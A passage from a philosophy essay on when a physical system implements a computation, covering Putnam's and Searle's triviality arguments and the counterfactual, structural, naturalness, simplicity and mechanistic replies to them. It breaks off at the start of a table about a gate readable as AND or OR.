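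The result is narrower than Putnam's because it applies only to systems that already have the right input-output behaviour for all inputs, not just the ones they received. Any such system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton with that behaviour.

### The prime tester that always outputs zero

The oddest case involves the two automata that always output 0. One does nothing else, while the other also works out whether each number it receives is prime. Suppose the simple device is a box with a slot for numbers and a display on which 0 is painted. We add a strip of paper that records each number as it arrives, and a dash for every second without one. The prime tester divides each number by 2, then by 3, and so on, until it finds a divisor or passes the number's square root. Part of the mapping looks like this.

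| Written on the strip | Matching state of the prime tester | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | testing whether 2 divides 9 | 0 |
| 9, – | testing whether 3 divides 9 | 0 |
| 9, –, – | 9 is not prime | 0 |
| 7 | testing whether 2 divides 7 | 0 |
| 7, – | 7 is prime | 0 |

If the box also has a dial, it fully meets the definition. Had somebody entered 7 instead of 9, it would have gone through the states that match the test of 7. But the box, which contains a painted zero and some paper, does nothing to work out that 9 is divisible by 3. Whoever writes out the mapping has to know this. Chalmers calls the result quite counterintuitive, but thinks we have to accept it as long as we describe computations as automata of this kind.

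An obvious remedy is to require that the states in the mapping affect what the system does. The writing on the strip doesn't affect the display, so it wouldn't count. Chalmers leaves the remedy open but doubts that it works. A machine that genuinely tests numbers for primality and then outputs 0 whatever the result wouldn't count either, because its calculations don't affect its output.

A slightly weaker form of the argument about behaviourism still applies. If two pupils multiply by different methods, and each carries a dial and a video camera that records the pupil's inputs, then each implements both methods. Functionalists could still distinguish the pupils' minds by their algorithms, but only when the pupils weren't carrying cameras, which is a weak defence against the argument.

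Chalmers adds an argument for the same conclusion that doesn't need the camera. By a standard theorem, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one. For instance, if we group Zero with Two and One with Three, the counter in fours becomes the parity machine. Suppose a system implements two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one. Plausibly, the system's mental properties come from the simpler automaton, and the rest is detail about how it is built. But then any two people who behave alike also think alike, because both implement the same simplest automaton. To avoid this result, a functionalist must either deny that mental properties come from the simpler automaton or stop treating minds as automata whose states have no internal structure.

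### Giant lookup tables

An input memory is also half of a giant lookup table, a device that Ned Block discussed in 1981. The device stores a tree with a branch for every possible series of inputs and an output at each point. It follows the branch that matches the inputs so far and gives the output stored there, without working anything out. The parity machine receives one of two possible inputs each second, so a tree covering twenty seconds ends in 1,048,576 branches, while the machine itself needs only two states. A tree for human conversation would be vastly larger.

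The lookup table's place in its tree records every input so far, so the tree is an input memory. If the table's outputs match a person's, the construction applies, and the table seems to implement every automaton that would produce that person's behaviour, including whichever one the person's brain implements. If computational sufficiency holds, the table would then have the person's mind.

Chalmers hedges here, since any tree in our world is finite. At the tree's outer edge the device has no next state, so it meets the definition only if we excuse failures at the end of the period. He notes that a human with a finite lifetime may need the same allowance. He adds that it would be troubling enough if an infinite lookup table were as conscious as we are.

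### Other causal replies

Like Chalmers, Chrisley (1994) thought that Putnam had asked too little of causation. He argued that the universal result no longer holds if computation involves both embeddedness, meaning inputs and outputs, and full causality. These requirements exclude the rock, but they don't obviously exclude the box with the painted zero, which has inputs and outputs, and in which each state of the strip, together with the next input, causes the state that follows. Chrisley also held that even if every system did implement every computation, computational descriptions could still be useful for explanation.

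Jack Copeland, who supplied the proof that Searle's wall lacked, called the result "Searle's theorem" and then tried to disarm it. In 1998 Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, examined his solution. Copeland starts from a formal specification of a machine and an algorithm for it, written as a set of axioms. An object computes a function if we can label its parts so that the axioms of a suitable specification come out true of it. The wall passes this test, but Copeland found three faults in the labelling:

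- The real computing happened elsewhere, on the machine whose registers somebody recorded, so the labels were assigned after the fact.
- The labels work only for the period that the recording covers.
- The axioms say what the machine does next in each condition, and the labelling gives no support to claims about what the wall would have done in other conditions.

Copeland therefore accepts only "honest" labellings, which must not be fitted to the run afterwards and must make the appropriate counterfactuals true. He thought either requirement alone was enough to dismiss the wall example.

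Scheutz replied with a new wall example, in which the wall's surface receives the inputs and its interior serves as the internal state. He divides time into intervals and labels the interior during the first interval as the automaton's starting state. In every later step, he labels whatever condition the surface is in as the next input, and gives the interior in the following interval the label that the automaton's table requires. Scheutz argues that this isn't fitted to the run afterwards, because the rule for assigning labels is fixed in advance for every possible series of inputs. The labelling itself is defined only for one particular series, so he finds it unclear what it would mean to ask about a different input. He suggests one could say that the counterfactual requirement is "vacuously satisfied".

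But the requirement was meant to exclude vacuous successes. Suppose we label the wall for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and then relabel it for 0, 0, 1, 1. The same surface and interior now count as different inputs and states, though the wall hasn't changed. When somebody presses the lamp switch instead of leaving it alone, the switch physically moves. Chalmers's definition requires a single mapping under which every row of the table holds, and this wall doesn't have one. At most, Scheutz has found a gap in Copeland's wording. He himself claims only to have shown that we still need a better theory of implementation, not to have revived Searle's theorem.

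### How reliable does a system have to be?

Scheutz notes that a desktop computer stops working properly in a strong magnetic field, so there are circumstances in which it wouldn't make the transitions its computation requires. If implementation required the right transitions under all circumstances, no physical system would implement a computation. Chalmers recognises the problem but is undecided about whether his condition should exclude extraordinary surroundings, and he doesn't say which surroundings would count as extraordinary.

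Treating the condition as a matter of degree avoids the need for a boundary. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering proposes weighing the possible interpretations of a physical system by how simple, reliable and counterfactually robust they are. It gives the example of an algorithm with two branches. If it is windy in London, Santa Claus should visit New York, and if it is calm, the Earth should go round the sun. On a calm day, the world carries out the second branch perfectly, but the interpretation still gets a low weight because wind in London wouldn't have brought Santa to New York.

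This vagueness suits the essay's own view, on which computations are relative to an interpretation. It suits Chalmers less well, because somebody has to choose the weights, and he wants it to be an objective matter whether something has a mind. But the vagueness doesn't help Putnam much, because the rock fails to behave as required even when a cloud passes, which hardly anyone would call an extraordinary circumstance.

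### How much the condition rules out

We can measure the condition's effect by counting automata. Take a device with four physical states and two possible inputs, ignoring outputs. A table for four states and two inputs has eight rows, each of which can lead to any of the four states, so there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible tables. The device has one fixed set of dispositions. If each formal state needs its own physical state and every row has to hold, we can choose only which physical state gets which name. There are 24 ways to do that, so the device implements at most 24 of the 65,536 tables.

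With *n* states and *k* inputs, the share is at most *n*! divided by *n* to the power *nk*, which shrinks extremely fast. For ten states and two inputs, the upper limit is about one in 28 trillion. This supports the idea that a computational description can be informative, because someone who learns that a ten-state device implements a particular ten-state table learns a great deal about what it would do.

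It seems too strict to object that even a tiny share of an enormous number is too many, and that a good account should leave each system with one computation or nearly so, since an ordinary laptop runs several programs at once. A more serious difficulty is that the count assumes a system with a definite, limited number of states, while the constructions with clocks and memories rely on spare states. After three seconds, the strip attached to the lamp switch can be in any of fifteen states, counting the blank strip and the shorter histories. Fifteen physical states can be sorted under four names in more ways than there are four-state tables, so the count no longer guarantees that any table is excluded. According to ordinary physics, even a pebble has far more than fifteen states.

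The counterfactual condition leaves some milder forms of the problem unsolved. The solar system meets it for whatever computations its laws of motion describe, because planets that had started elsewhere would still have moved as gravity requires. The condition also still allows renaming. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a system that can be interpreted as performing either of the logical operations AND and OR. For instance, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. It behaves correctly for all four combinations of inputs on either reading, so testing what it would have done with other inputs cannot decide between them.

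*Computation in Context* (2024) finds no clear winner among the replies to Putnam and Searle. The counterfactual condition defeats the arguments Putnam and Searle actually gave, and any acceptable account of implementation probably has to include something like it. But the condition can't by itself distinguish a machine that works out an answer from one that only keeps a record of the question. A real prime tester holds the number in one place and the current divisor in another, and either can change while the other stays the same. The box with the painted zero has no part that holds the divisor, and Chalmers's next step is to require such a part.

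## Requiring separate physical parts for separate parts of the computation

A finite automaton that tests for primes combines the number it is testing and the divisor it is trying into a single state. "91, trying 3" is one state and "91, trying 4" is another, and the automaton's table doesn't show that they share a number. A strip of paper could therefore count as implementing a prime tester, because each entry on the strip only had to match one whole state. Chalmers attributed this problem to using abstract machines whose states have no parts, and proposed using machines whose states do.

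He calls it a combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a list of components, each of which can take a limited number of values. Each component has a rule that gives its next value from the current values of all the components and any input. Many rules use only a few of those values. For example, a cellular automaton is a grid of cells that switch on and off, and each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its neighbours.

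A physical system implements such an automaton if it meets three requirements:

1. Each component has its own region of the system, and no two components share one.
2. A mapping matches the physical conditions of each region with the values of its component, and similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
3. For every combination of component values and every input, being in the matching conditions causes the system to enter conditions, and produce outputs, that match what the rules require.

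The third requirement extends the counterfactual condition to every combination of the components' values, including combinations that never occur in any run.

### A two-bit counter, whole and in parts

Treated as an ordinary finite automaton, a counter that cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11 has four states, each with one successor. A stopwatch that never resets implements it reliably if we match readings 1, 5, 9 and so on with the first state, readings 2, 6, 10 and so on with the second, and likewise for the other two.

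As a combinatorial state automaton, the counter has two components, a high bit and a low bit. The low bit flips at every step, and the high bit flips only if the low bit is 1.

| High bit | Low bit | Next high bit | Next low bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two wheels, each showing 0 or 1, can implement a two-bit counter. A motor turns the low wheel one step every second, and whenever that wheel passes from 1 to 0, a peg on it pushes the high wheel one step. If someone turned the wheels by hand to any of the four combinations, the next step would still be correct.

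We might try to do the same with two stopwatches lying side by side, one for each bit.

| Left stopwatch | High bit | Right stopwatch | Low bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

As long as the stopwatches start together, they go through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, as they should. But suppose the left stopwatch had shown 1 while the right one showed 2. These readings stand for 01, so the next state should be 10, but a second later the stopwatches would show 2 and 3, which stand for 00. Other labels wouldn't help, because the left stopwatch goes from 1 to 2 whatever the right one shows. If its reading of 1 stands for 0, its reading of 2 would have to stand for 0 when the low bit was 0 and for 1 when the low bit was 1. The wheels succeed because the peg makes the left wheel's movement depend on the right wheel.

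If the components didn't have to occupy separate regions, a single stopwatch would be enough to implement the counter. We could define the high bit as 0 when the reading is 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on, and the low bit as 0 when the reading is odd. The stopwatch would then satisfy every row of the counter's table. Chalmers proves more generally that if a component can be any property of the whole system, anything that implements the unstructured automaton also implements the structured one. A much later theorem about neural networks relies on a similar freedom to spread a component over the whole system.

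### How fast the conditionals multiply

An automaton with *n* components that each take *k* values has *k*ⁿ possible combinations of values. The implementation condition imposes at least one conditional for each combination, and more if there are several possible inputs.

| Components | Values of each | Conditionals, without inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
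| 300 | 2 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers uses the case in the last row. Each conditional there requires one particular outcome out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so he estimates that an arbitrary set of states has less than a one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) chance of satisfying all of them.

That figure is a little misleading, because it treats the labels as fixed in advance, when somebody constructing a triviality argument chooses them to fit. Putnam's argument fails for the structured automaton because of how often we have to reuse a label, not because of the number of conditionals. An unstructured automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states has just as many conditionals, but it has a separate label for every state, and a clock and a dial with enough states satisfy all the conditionals. The structured automaton has only 10,000 labels, ten for each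 of its thousand regions, and each label appears in a tenth of all the conditionals.

In a small case, we can calculate the chance that a random device implements a computation under at least one choice of labels. Suppose a device has two regions with four physical conditions each, so the whole device has sixteen, and which of the sixteen follows each one is random. If every condition must have a label, the device has about a one in twenty chance of implementing the four-state counter under some labelling, but less than a one in ten million chance of implementing the two-part counter.

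Putnam's rock fails for the same reason as the two stopwatches. His construction labels the whole state of the rock minute by minute, but doesn't specify how one corner of the rock would have behaved if another corner had been different. Searle's wall would need a separate region for every memory cell that WordStar uses, and each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states of the others. Chalmers admits he can't prove that ordinary objects fail, since for all we know every proton has an infinitely rich inner structure, but he thinks anyone who relies on this possibility needs a remarkably strong argument.

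The new condition also improves his answer about the person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. A combinatorial state automaton can be hard to implement even without inputs, so it is enough that the person's neurons would have affected one another differently if some of them had been in other states.

### Records that swallow the universe

Chalmers found a way around his own definition, in which each region copies the records of all the regions at every step. Giving each region only its own input memory doesn't work, because its next state then depends only on its own record and the input, as with the stopwatches. In the two-part counter, if the left strip reads 0 and the right strip reads 1, both read 01 a second later, and 0101 a second after that. Each string contains the complete history of both parts, so we can work out which value it should stand for on the left and which on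 the right. If someone swapped in a different strip on one side, the next string would be different too, and we could also label it correctly, so every conditional holds.

The drawback is that the strings grow exponentially. With two components, they double in length at every step, so a one-symbol string has about 10³⁰ symbols after a hundred steps. With three, they triple, and the same string has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ symbols after a hundred steps. Chalmers estimates that, for an automaton as complex as a brain, the system would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

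Chalmers still finds the example troubling, because such a system is logically possible and doesn't seem to be running the computation. The system is no counterexample if computational sufficiency holds only given the actual laws of nature, since those laws forbid it. But if sufficiency holds as a matter of logic, the bloated system would have a mind too. Chalmers would rather exclude the system, and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he develops neither idea.

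Chalmers also worries that the condition excludes too much. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space and uses pointers to find it again, so a variable has no fixed region. He suggests either loosening the idea of independence or relating the machine to the computation in two stages. In the two-stage version, the machine implements a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the simpler one.

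### Does one kind of automaton cover every computation?

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, says an account of implementation should be clear, block the triviality arguments, and explain computation without mentioning minds. The last requirement matters because cognitive scientists hope to explain minds in terms of computation. Sprevak thinks meeting any two of these requirements is easy but meeting all three is hard.

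Sprevak's first challenge is that Chalmers's account isn't general enough. Chalmers applies it to other machines by translating them into combinatorial state automata. Sprevak accepts that the translation preserves what a machine computes, but denies that it preserves how the machine computes it. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, and engineers trade one off against the other, since a machine with few head states needs more on the tape. In the translation, head and tape become entries in a single list, and the definition doesn't require them to be physically different kinds of thing. A Turing machine at square 1 also has to pass every square in between to read square 15,000, while any component of a combinatorial state automaton can depend directly on any other.

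One could mark some components as data and others as control, and add marks for the other lost features. Sprevak replies that this amounts to rebuilding the Turing machine inside the new formalism. He also says that marks suited to Turing machines would be wrong for quantum computers or the lambda calculus, Church's formalism for defining functions. He thinks models in cognitive science fit even worse. For example, the parts of MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, change continuously and run without a common clock.

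In *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, Brown (2012) adds that these automata can perform any computation in a single step, because a component's rule can be any function of the whole list. Miłkowski (2011) objects that Chalmers pays too little attention to what a system actually implements.

Shagrir reports that Chalmers admits difficulties with the translation but thinks he can extend the account to other formalisms, including ones with continuous quantities.

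However, the challenge does little to support Putnam and Searle. If a Turing machine needs a physical difference between head and tape in addition to everything Chalmers requires, fewer objects implement it. Sprevak has shown that the definition is incomplete as an account of algorithms, and a more complete one would be harder for a rock to satisfy.

### What is a mapping?

Sprevak also asks what the mapping between physical and formal states is. If it depends on somebody's mind, the account fails his third test. If it holds automatically once both sides exist, as "taller than" holds between two people given their heights, then the abstract automaton has to exist, and philosophers disagree about whether mathematical objects do. Sprevak recognises that every science that uses mathematics faces this question, but he argues that Chalmers keeps representation out of his account because it is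 poorly understood, and should hold mappings to the same standard.

This seems the least damaging of the three challenges. Chalmers describes a computation as "simply an abstract specification of causal organization", and for a finite automaton we can write out that specification without mentioning abstract objects. To implement the two-part counter, a device needs two separate regions, each with two kinds of condition. The second region must always change, and the first must change only when the second is in one particular kind of condition. These requirements concern only the device. They leave open which kinds of condition are allowed, but that is a question about physical states.

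### A triviality argument for automata with parts

The third challenge is the most serious. Sprevak first shows that writing states as lists does not by itself block Putnam's argument. We can encode any list of numbers as a single number by using them as exponents of successive primes and multiplying the results. For the two-part counter, we multiply 2 to the power of the high bit by 3 to the power of the low bit, so 00, 01, 10, 11 becomes 1, 3, 2, 6. The result is an unstructured automaton with the same transitions, so blocking the argument depends entirely on the requirement that the components be physically independent.

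Chalmers explains independence by separate regions, and Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because a system can keep two components in the same place, for example as radio signals at different frequencies. Early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, and told the pulses apart by their timing. To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, he constructs a new triviality argument:

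1. Choose an object, such as a rock, and pick out as many regions as the automaton has components. The regions must not overlap, but they must share borders.
2. Each region is an open system in its own right, so by Putnam's theorem it implements every automaton without inputs. At any moment we can match it with whatever state we like.
3. Treat the borders as the inputs and outputs through which the regions affect one another. If inputs and outputs need only some mapping, and no particular physical character, this adds hardly any constraint.
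4. Match each region with a small automaton that takes the states of the others as its inputs, and choose these automata so that together they follow the rules of the combinatorial state automaton.
5. Whenever the regions are in states matching one list, they then go into states matching the next list. So the rock implements the whole automaton.

Sprevak adds that it isn't hard to extend the argument to counterfactuals, but he doesn't do so, and it looks much harder than he suggests. If we divide a rock into two halves, one for each bit of the counter, the labels fit the actual run. But if the left half had been in its first condition while the right half was in its second, the left half would have had to go into a condition that stands for 1. Something crossing the border between the halves would therefore have to depend on which bit the right half stood for.

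We could give each half an input memory. If the right half then passes on its whole record, the records grow at the rate Chalmers calculated. If it passes on only the bit, some mechanism has to extract the bit from the record, and an object with such a mechanism in every region would really be counting. So the argument seems to work only for a system that is impossibly large or one that computes in the ordinary sense. This doesn't answer Sprevak's objection that regions aren't necessary, which Chalmers had already partly conceded when he discussed virtual memory.

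Brown also argues that combinatorial state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones these automata were meant to exclude. Shagrir reports that Chalmers, in his published reply, *The Varieties of Computation*, required dials and input memories to make a causal difference to the system's outputs. Chalmers disagrees with Sprevak and others and still explains independence by separable regions, though he admits that this may rule out some good implementations. He tentatively considers also requiring natural groupings of physical states and uniform mechanisms, but says it isn't obvious how to state these requirements precisely.

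Shagrir concluded in 2022 that Chalmers had gone a long way towards avoiding the damaging form of triviality. He knew of no modified proof that rocks and walls meet the stricter conditions. Sprevak thinks the demand for independent components is right and only needs a satisfactory definition. He would explain independence in terms of what the parts represent, an approach Chalmers wants to avoid.

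### Rescorla's elevator

All of this assumes that a theory of implementation should define implementation in other terms. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla doesn't offer such a definition. He points out that scientists get by without defining force, virus or interest rate in this way, and he sees no reason to hold computer science to a higher standard. He also notes that Chalmers never defines the relation between a program and the automaton it is translated into, so Chalmers's account isn't fully reductive either.

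Rescorla's own theory is that a system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it. A model specifies possible states, inputs, a rule for moving from one state to the next and, often, a starting state. The description is accurate if the system can be in these states and receive these inputs, would follow the rule from any of the states on any of the inputs, and begins in the starting state unless something interferes.

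Rescorla disagrees with Chalmers about what can count as a state. He imagines an architect who orders an elevator that implements a model with four states, defined by whether the door is open or closed and whether the elevator is on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a stationary box with the same four buttons and a red light that is on when the elevator should be on the first floor and off when it should be on the second. The box has exactly the pattern of transitions the architect ordered, but she fires the engineer because pressing the button for up only turns off the light.

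Rescorla agrees with her, because the model describes a system that travels between floors, and the box doesn't. He concludes that having the right causal pattern is not always enough to implement a computation. He finds similar models throughout robotics, such as one for a driverless car with a state for waiting at an intersection. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the four-way pattern is the computation and the floors are an engineering requirement. Rescorla answers that engineers include the floors in the model's states, and that a theory of implementation should cover the models scientists actually use.

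In some models, what a state represents is also part of its description. Rescorla's example is a machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. He considers two physically identical copies, one in a society that uses base ten and the other in a society that uses base thirteen. Given the numerals 115 and 20, both write 15, which is the correct remainder in base ten. In base thirteen, 115, 20 and 15 stand for 187, 26 and 18, but dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5. On Rescorla's view, only the base-ten copy implements the model, although the two have the same causal structure. He doesn't conclude that all computing involves representation, since the elevator's states represent nothing.

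Considered purely as a mathematical object, an automaton's table could just as well mean that a system goes to the state after the one listed. Rescorla holds that the practice of the scientists who use a model fixes its meaning, and that implementation is therefore relative to a practice. Searle might welcome this, but Rescorla denies that it makes computing subjective. Whether a cook has added salt is a matter of fact, even though the words of the recipe have their meaning by convention.

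This gives him an answer to Putnam and Searle. A wall can't travel between floors, and most objects represent no numbers, so they don't implement these models no matter how anyone groups their molecules. But he concedes that this doesn't help with models whose states are only positions in a causal pattern. For those he would borrow requirements that others have proposed, such as counterfactuals, separate components, natural states and uniform mechanisms, though he doesn't claim that they resolve every worry about triviality.

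Chalmers's version of computational sufficiency concerns models of that kind, because he wants a mind to depend on causal organization, whatever its parts are made of. The threat that a rock might think therefore does not change from Chalmers's account. It troubles Rescorla less than it would trouble Chalmers, because Rescorla argues elsewhere that contemporary cognitive science does not support Chalmers's purely structural view of mental computation.

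## Requiring natural states, functions or content

Two stopwatches lying side by side fail to implement the two-part counter only because of combinations that never occur, such as a reading of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who examined the triviality arguments in 2009, doubts that implementation depends on such combinations. Chalmers had suggested to him that every physical condition standing for a value of one component must work alongside every condition standing for any value of the others. Godfrey-Smith replies that a creature can keep the same functional organization from youth to old age while its parts change, and that nobody would require it to work with one organ in its infant condition and the others in their last year.

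If he is right, the stopwatches pass, because all four combinations of high and low bit occur as they run together, and each leads to the correct next one. The problem is now that readings 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the left stopwatch are all labelled as a high bit of 0, though they have nothing in common that 3 and 4 lack.

### Natural groupings of states

Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can resist the triviality arguments by restricting which physical conditions count as the same state. Conditions could then share a formal state only if they had something physical in common besides their place in the mapping. This restriction would rule out Putnam's rock but not the lamp switch.

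We also expect groupings in other sciences to be natural. Suppose a doctor sees seven patients with unrelated complaints and calls the first, third, fifth and seventh complaints "condition A" and the rest "condition B". If the doctor then announces that A and B alternate, this is not a medical discovery, because the pattern comes only from how the doctor assigned the labels.

The restriction creates a problem for functionalists, though. Many of them treat functional description as autonomous, meaning that it can be true of a creature whatever the creature is made of. If the states it describes must also be natural groupings of physical conditions, we have to examine the physics before we can say whether the description applies. For example, if a Martian's pain took a dozen physically unrelated forms, there might not be one state that counts as the Martian's pain.

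Scheutz, who had relabelled Searle's wall in 1998, proposed a source for the natural groupings in 2001. As Shagrir reports, the proposal makes implementation relative to an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, which sorts physical conditions into types. Under that sorting, every system has a characteristic automaton, which captures its whole causal structure and leaves out its physical qualities. The system implements another automaton only if that automaton is no more complex than the characteristic one, which means roughly that anything implementing the characteristic automaton also implements the other. In circuit theory a switch is either open or closed, so the lamp switch has a characteristic automaton with two states. It is therefore a parity machine, but it doesn't count in fours, because circuit theory has no type for slightly worn contacts.

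Whether a system counts as a computer can depend on which theory we use to identify its physical types. Moore showed in 1990 that the motion of a single particle, bouncing between straight and parabolic mirrors, can contain a universal Turing machine, with the tape and the table of instructions in the binary digits of the particle's position. The particle is a general-purpose computer if our theory treats every digit as a physical type of its own, but not if it recognizes only the digits an instrument could measure.

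Shagrir objects that a functionalist can't make this choice fairly. An engineer can choose circuit theory because it suits the engineer's goals. But a functionalist who describes brains finely and rocks coarsely needs a reason for the difference, and "because brains have minds" would be circular. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which tries to find computational structure that doesn't depend on an observer, grants that any scientific account has to choose its variables and boundaries. That's true, but it answers Shagrir only if we apply the same standard to the brain and the rock.

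Chalmers has a more basic doubt. He suspects that there is no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and the worn contacts support this suspicion. The conditions left by 0, 4 or 8 presses have in common a degree of wear that falls into one of several narrow ranges. This property is less natural than "the circuit is open" and more natural than Putnam's *a*, and it is hard to say which side of a line it would fall on.

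### Simplicity in place of naturalness

A defender of naturalness could rank interpretations as more or less natural without drawing a sharp line between natural and unnatural ones. Millhouse (2019) proposes an exact way to do this in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. He defines an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions in the physical system, such as pressing a button. The interpretation must preserve counterfactuals, so what the machine would have done on other inputs has to match what the physical system would have done under the corresponding interventions. Millhouse then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one.

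The program for treating the lamp switch as a parity machine needs little more than one line, which maps a closed circuit to Odd and an open one to Even. The program for treating the switch as a counter in fours has to list the range of wear left by each number of presses, and the list grows with every press unless the wear is perfectly regular. The program for the rock is far longer and has to mark out regions in a space with an astronomical number of dimensions.

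Millhouse measures an interpretation's length relative to the machine's complexity, so that a word processor isn't penalized for being more complex than a flip-flop. He makes implementation a matter of degree, and considers versions with a threshold but doesn't endorse them. The measure also depends somewhat on the programming language, since changing the language can lengthen every program by up to a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters for a word processor, but for a two-state automaton the translator may be longer than anything we are comparing.

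One objection to a simplicity criterion is that it would give a low score to ordinary computers, which plainly run their programs. Chalmers had worried about virtual memory, which keeps moving data around, and Joslin (2006) argued that such features make the mapping from a computer's hardware to its software very complicated. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. One reason to agree is that the computer keeps a table of where everything is, and the mapping can use that table. Joslin also imagined a harmless virus that computes some digits of π on one computer, then carries them to the next. Millhouse thinks his criterion gives the right answer for each computer.

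The box with the painted zero is harder to exclude. It has a strip of paper that records every number it receives, so an interpretation could read the strip and run a prime tester on the numbers. That program is only slightly longer than the prime tester, which makes the interpretation very simple relative to the machine. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, regardless of how much computation the program does.

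The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested asking instead whether the system reduces the work of computing. If somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess, we can ask whether a program that consults the waterfall finds good moves more easily than one that doesn't. If it has no advantage, the program is playing the chess and the waterfall contributes nothing. The box fails this test because its strip shows only which number we have to check.

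### Computers as mechanisms with a function

A more everyday reason to ignore the wear on the contacts is that the switch isn't for counting in fours. Piccinini's mechanistic account makes a system's function part of the definition of computing. On this account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A mechanism consists of organized parts that together do something, as the parts of a pump move water. The rule links inputs, and any internal states, to outputs.

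Piccinini's vehicles are the physical variables that the mechanism works on, such as voltages, and they needn't represent anything. They must be medium-independent, meaning that the rule is defined only by differences between them, such as high and low, and not by what they are made of. Shagrir notes that Piccinini once required all computation to turn strings of digits into other strings of digits, but now requires this only of digital computation.

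The account excludes the solar system, which meets the counterfactual condition but has no function. It also excludes stomachs, which have a function, because any rule for digestion has to mention acids and proteins. The rock, the wall and the box with the painted zero, which somebody built to display 0, all lack the right kind of function. Chalmers had doubted that causal relevance could distinguish this box from a machine that tests for primes and then outputs 0 whatever the result. Piccinini can distinguish them because the machine's parts have the function of testing for primes, even if the result never reaches the output.

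Functions also allow for mistakes. If a calculator shows 390 for 17 × 23, we say it has miscomputed. On the mapping account, it has implemented a different automaton and made no mistake.

Miłkowski defends a similar account, in which a researcher who wants to give a good explanation has to describe the pattern of transitions, the parts that produce them, and the surroundings in which the whole mechanism works.

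These advantages depend on a theory of what gives things their functions. Piccinini defines a function as a regular contribution to the goals of organisms, which include survival and whatever people want from their tools. So a system's physical structure alone doesn't determine whether it computes. A perfect laptop that formed by chance on a lifeless planet would contribute to nobody's goals, so it would apparently compute nothing. The lamp switch might also begin to count in fours if a technician started using the wear to schedule repairs. Shagrir agrees with Piccinini that medium independence isn't enough for computing, but doubts that function is the missing requirement.

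Joe Dewhurst has tried to give an account of computation that relies on mechanisms but not on functions. On this account, what a mechanism computes depends partly on the perspective of whoever is explaining it. Coelho Mollo argues against this result in *Against computational perspectivalism*. Philosophers had hoped to give cognitive science an objective, nontrivial notion of computation, and it's hard to see how they can if the computation varies with the explainer.

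*Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023) argues against the other half of the definition, medium independence, because it either lets too many systems count as computing or excludes neural systems. For example, a heart described abstractly enough turns one pattern of rises and falls into another, and something other than blood could carry those patterns, so the heart would count as computing. If we exclude the heart because it depends on the properties of blood, we may have to exclude neurons as well, since their signals depend on particular chemicals.

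### Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account

Piccinini has since changed his mind about the form a theory should take. In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, the book that Kersten reviewed, he and Neal Anderson return to mappings, with a strict condition they call physical-computational equivalence. Roughly, the physical description of the system must capture as much of the computation as the formal description does. The system's own physics, rather than the choice of mapping, must lead from the state that stands for the input to the state that stands for the output.

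The condition excludes Putnam's rock because the mapping already contains the automaton's whole run. The mapping for the lamp switch doesn't have to contain the run, because once we have matched "on" with Odd, the switch itself determines whether the next state is Odd or Even.

One reason for returning to mappings is that they directly connect physical things to abstract ones, a relation the mechanistic account never fully explained. Calling a voltage medium-independent means leaving out some of its physical details, but a physical process doesn't become a mathematical object however many details we leave out.

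Anderson and Piccinini present their account as a way of uniting the counterfactual, causal, mechanistic and semantic proposals. A pragmatist can ask why they need uniting. The number of things on a bookshelf depends on whether we count volumes, pages or atoms, and we choose according to what we want to know, without looking for a further principle that separates legitimate counts from illegitimate ones. Perhaps computational descriptions are the same, and scientists should use whichever kind suits their purpose. This is a fair challenge for science, but it doesn't help someone who believes in computational sufficiency, because whether a rock has a mind can't depend on what we want to know about the rock.

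### A gate that is both AND and OR

The examples of unwanted computations so far have involved strange groupings, idle records or objects that nobody built to compute. Shagrir describes a simple device that has none of these features but still implements two different computations. It has two inputs and one output, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage is low if it is below 2.5, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. The device gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise.

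To treat the device as a logic gate, we must decide which voltages count as 1. Only high voltages do on a strict reading, but middle voltages do too on a lenient one. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

| Inputs | Output | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
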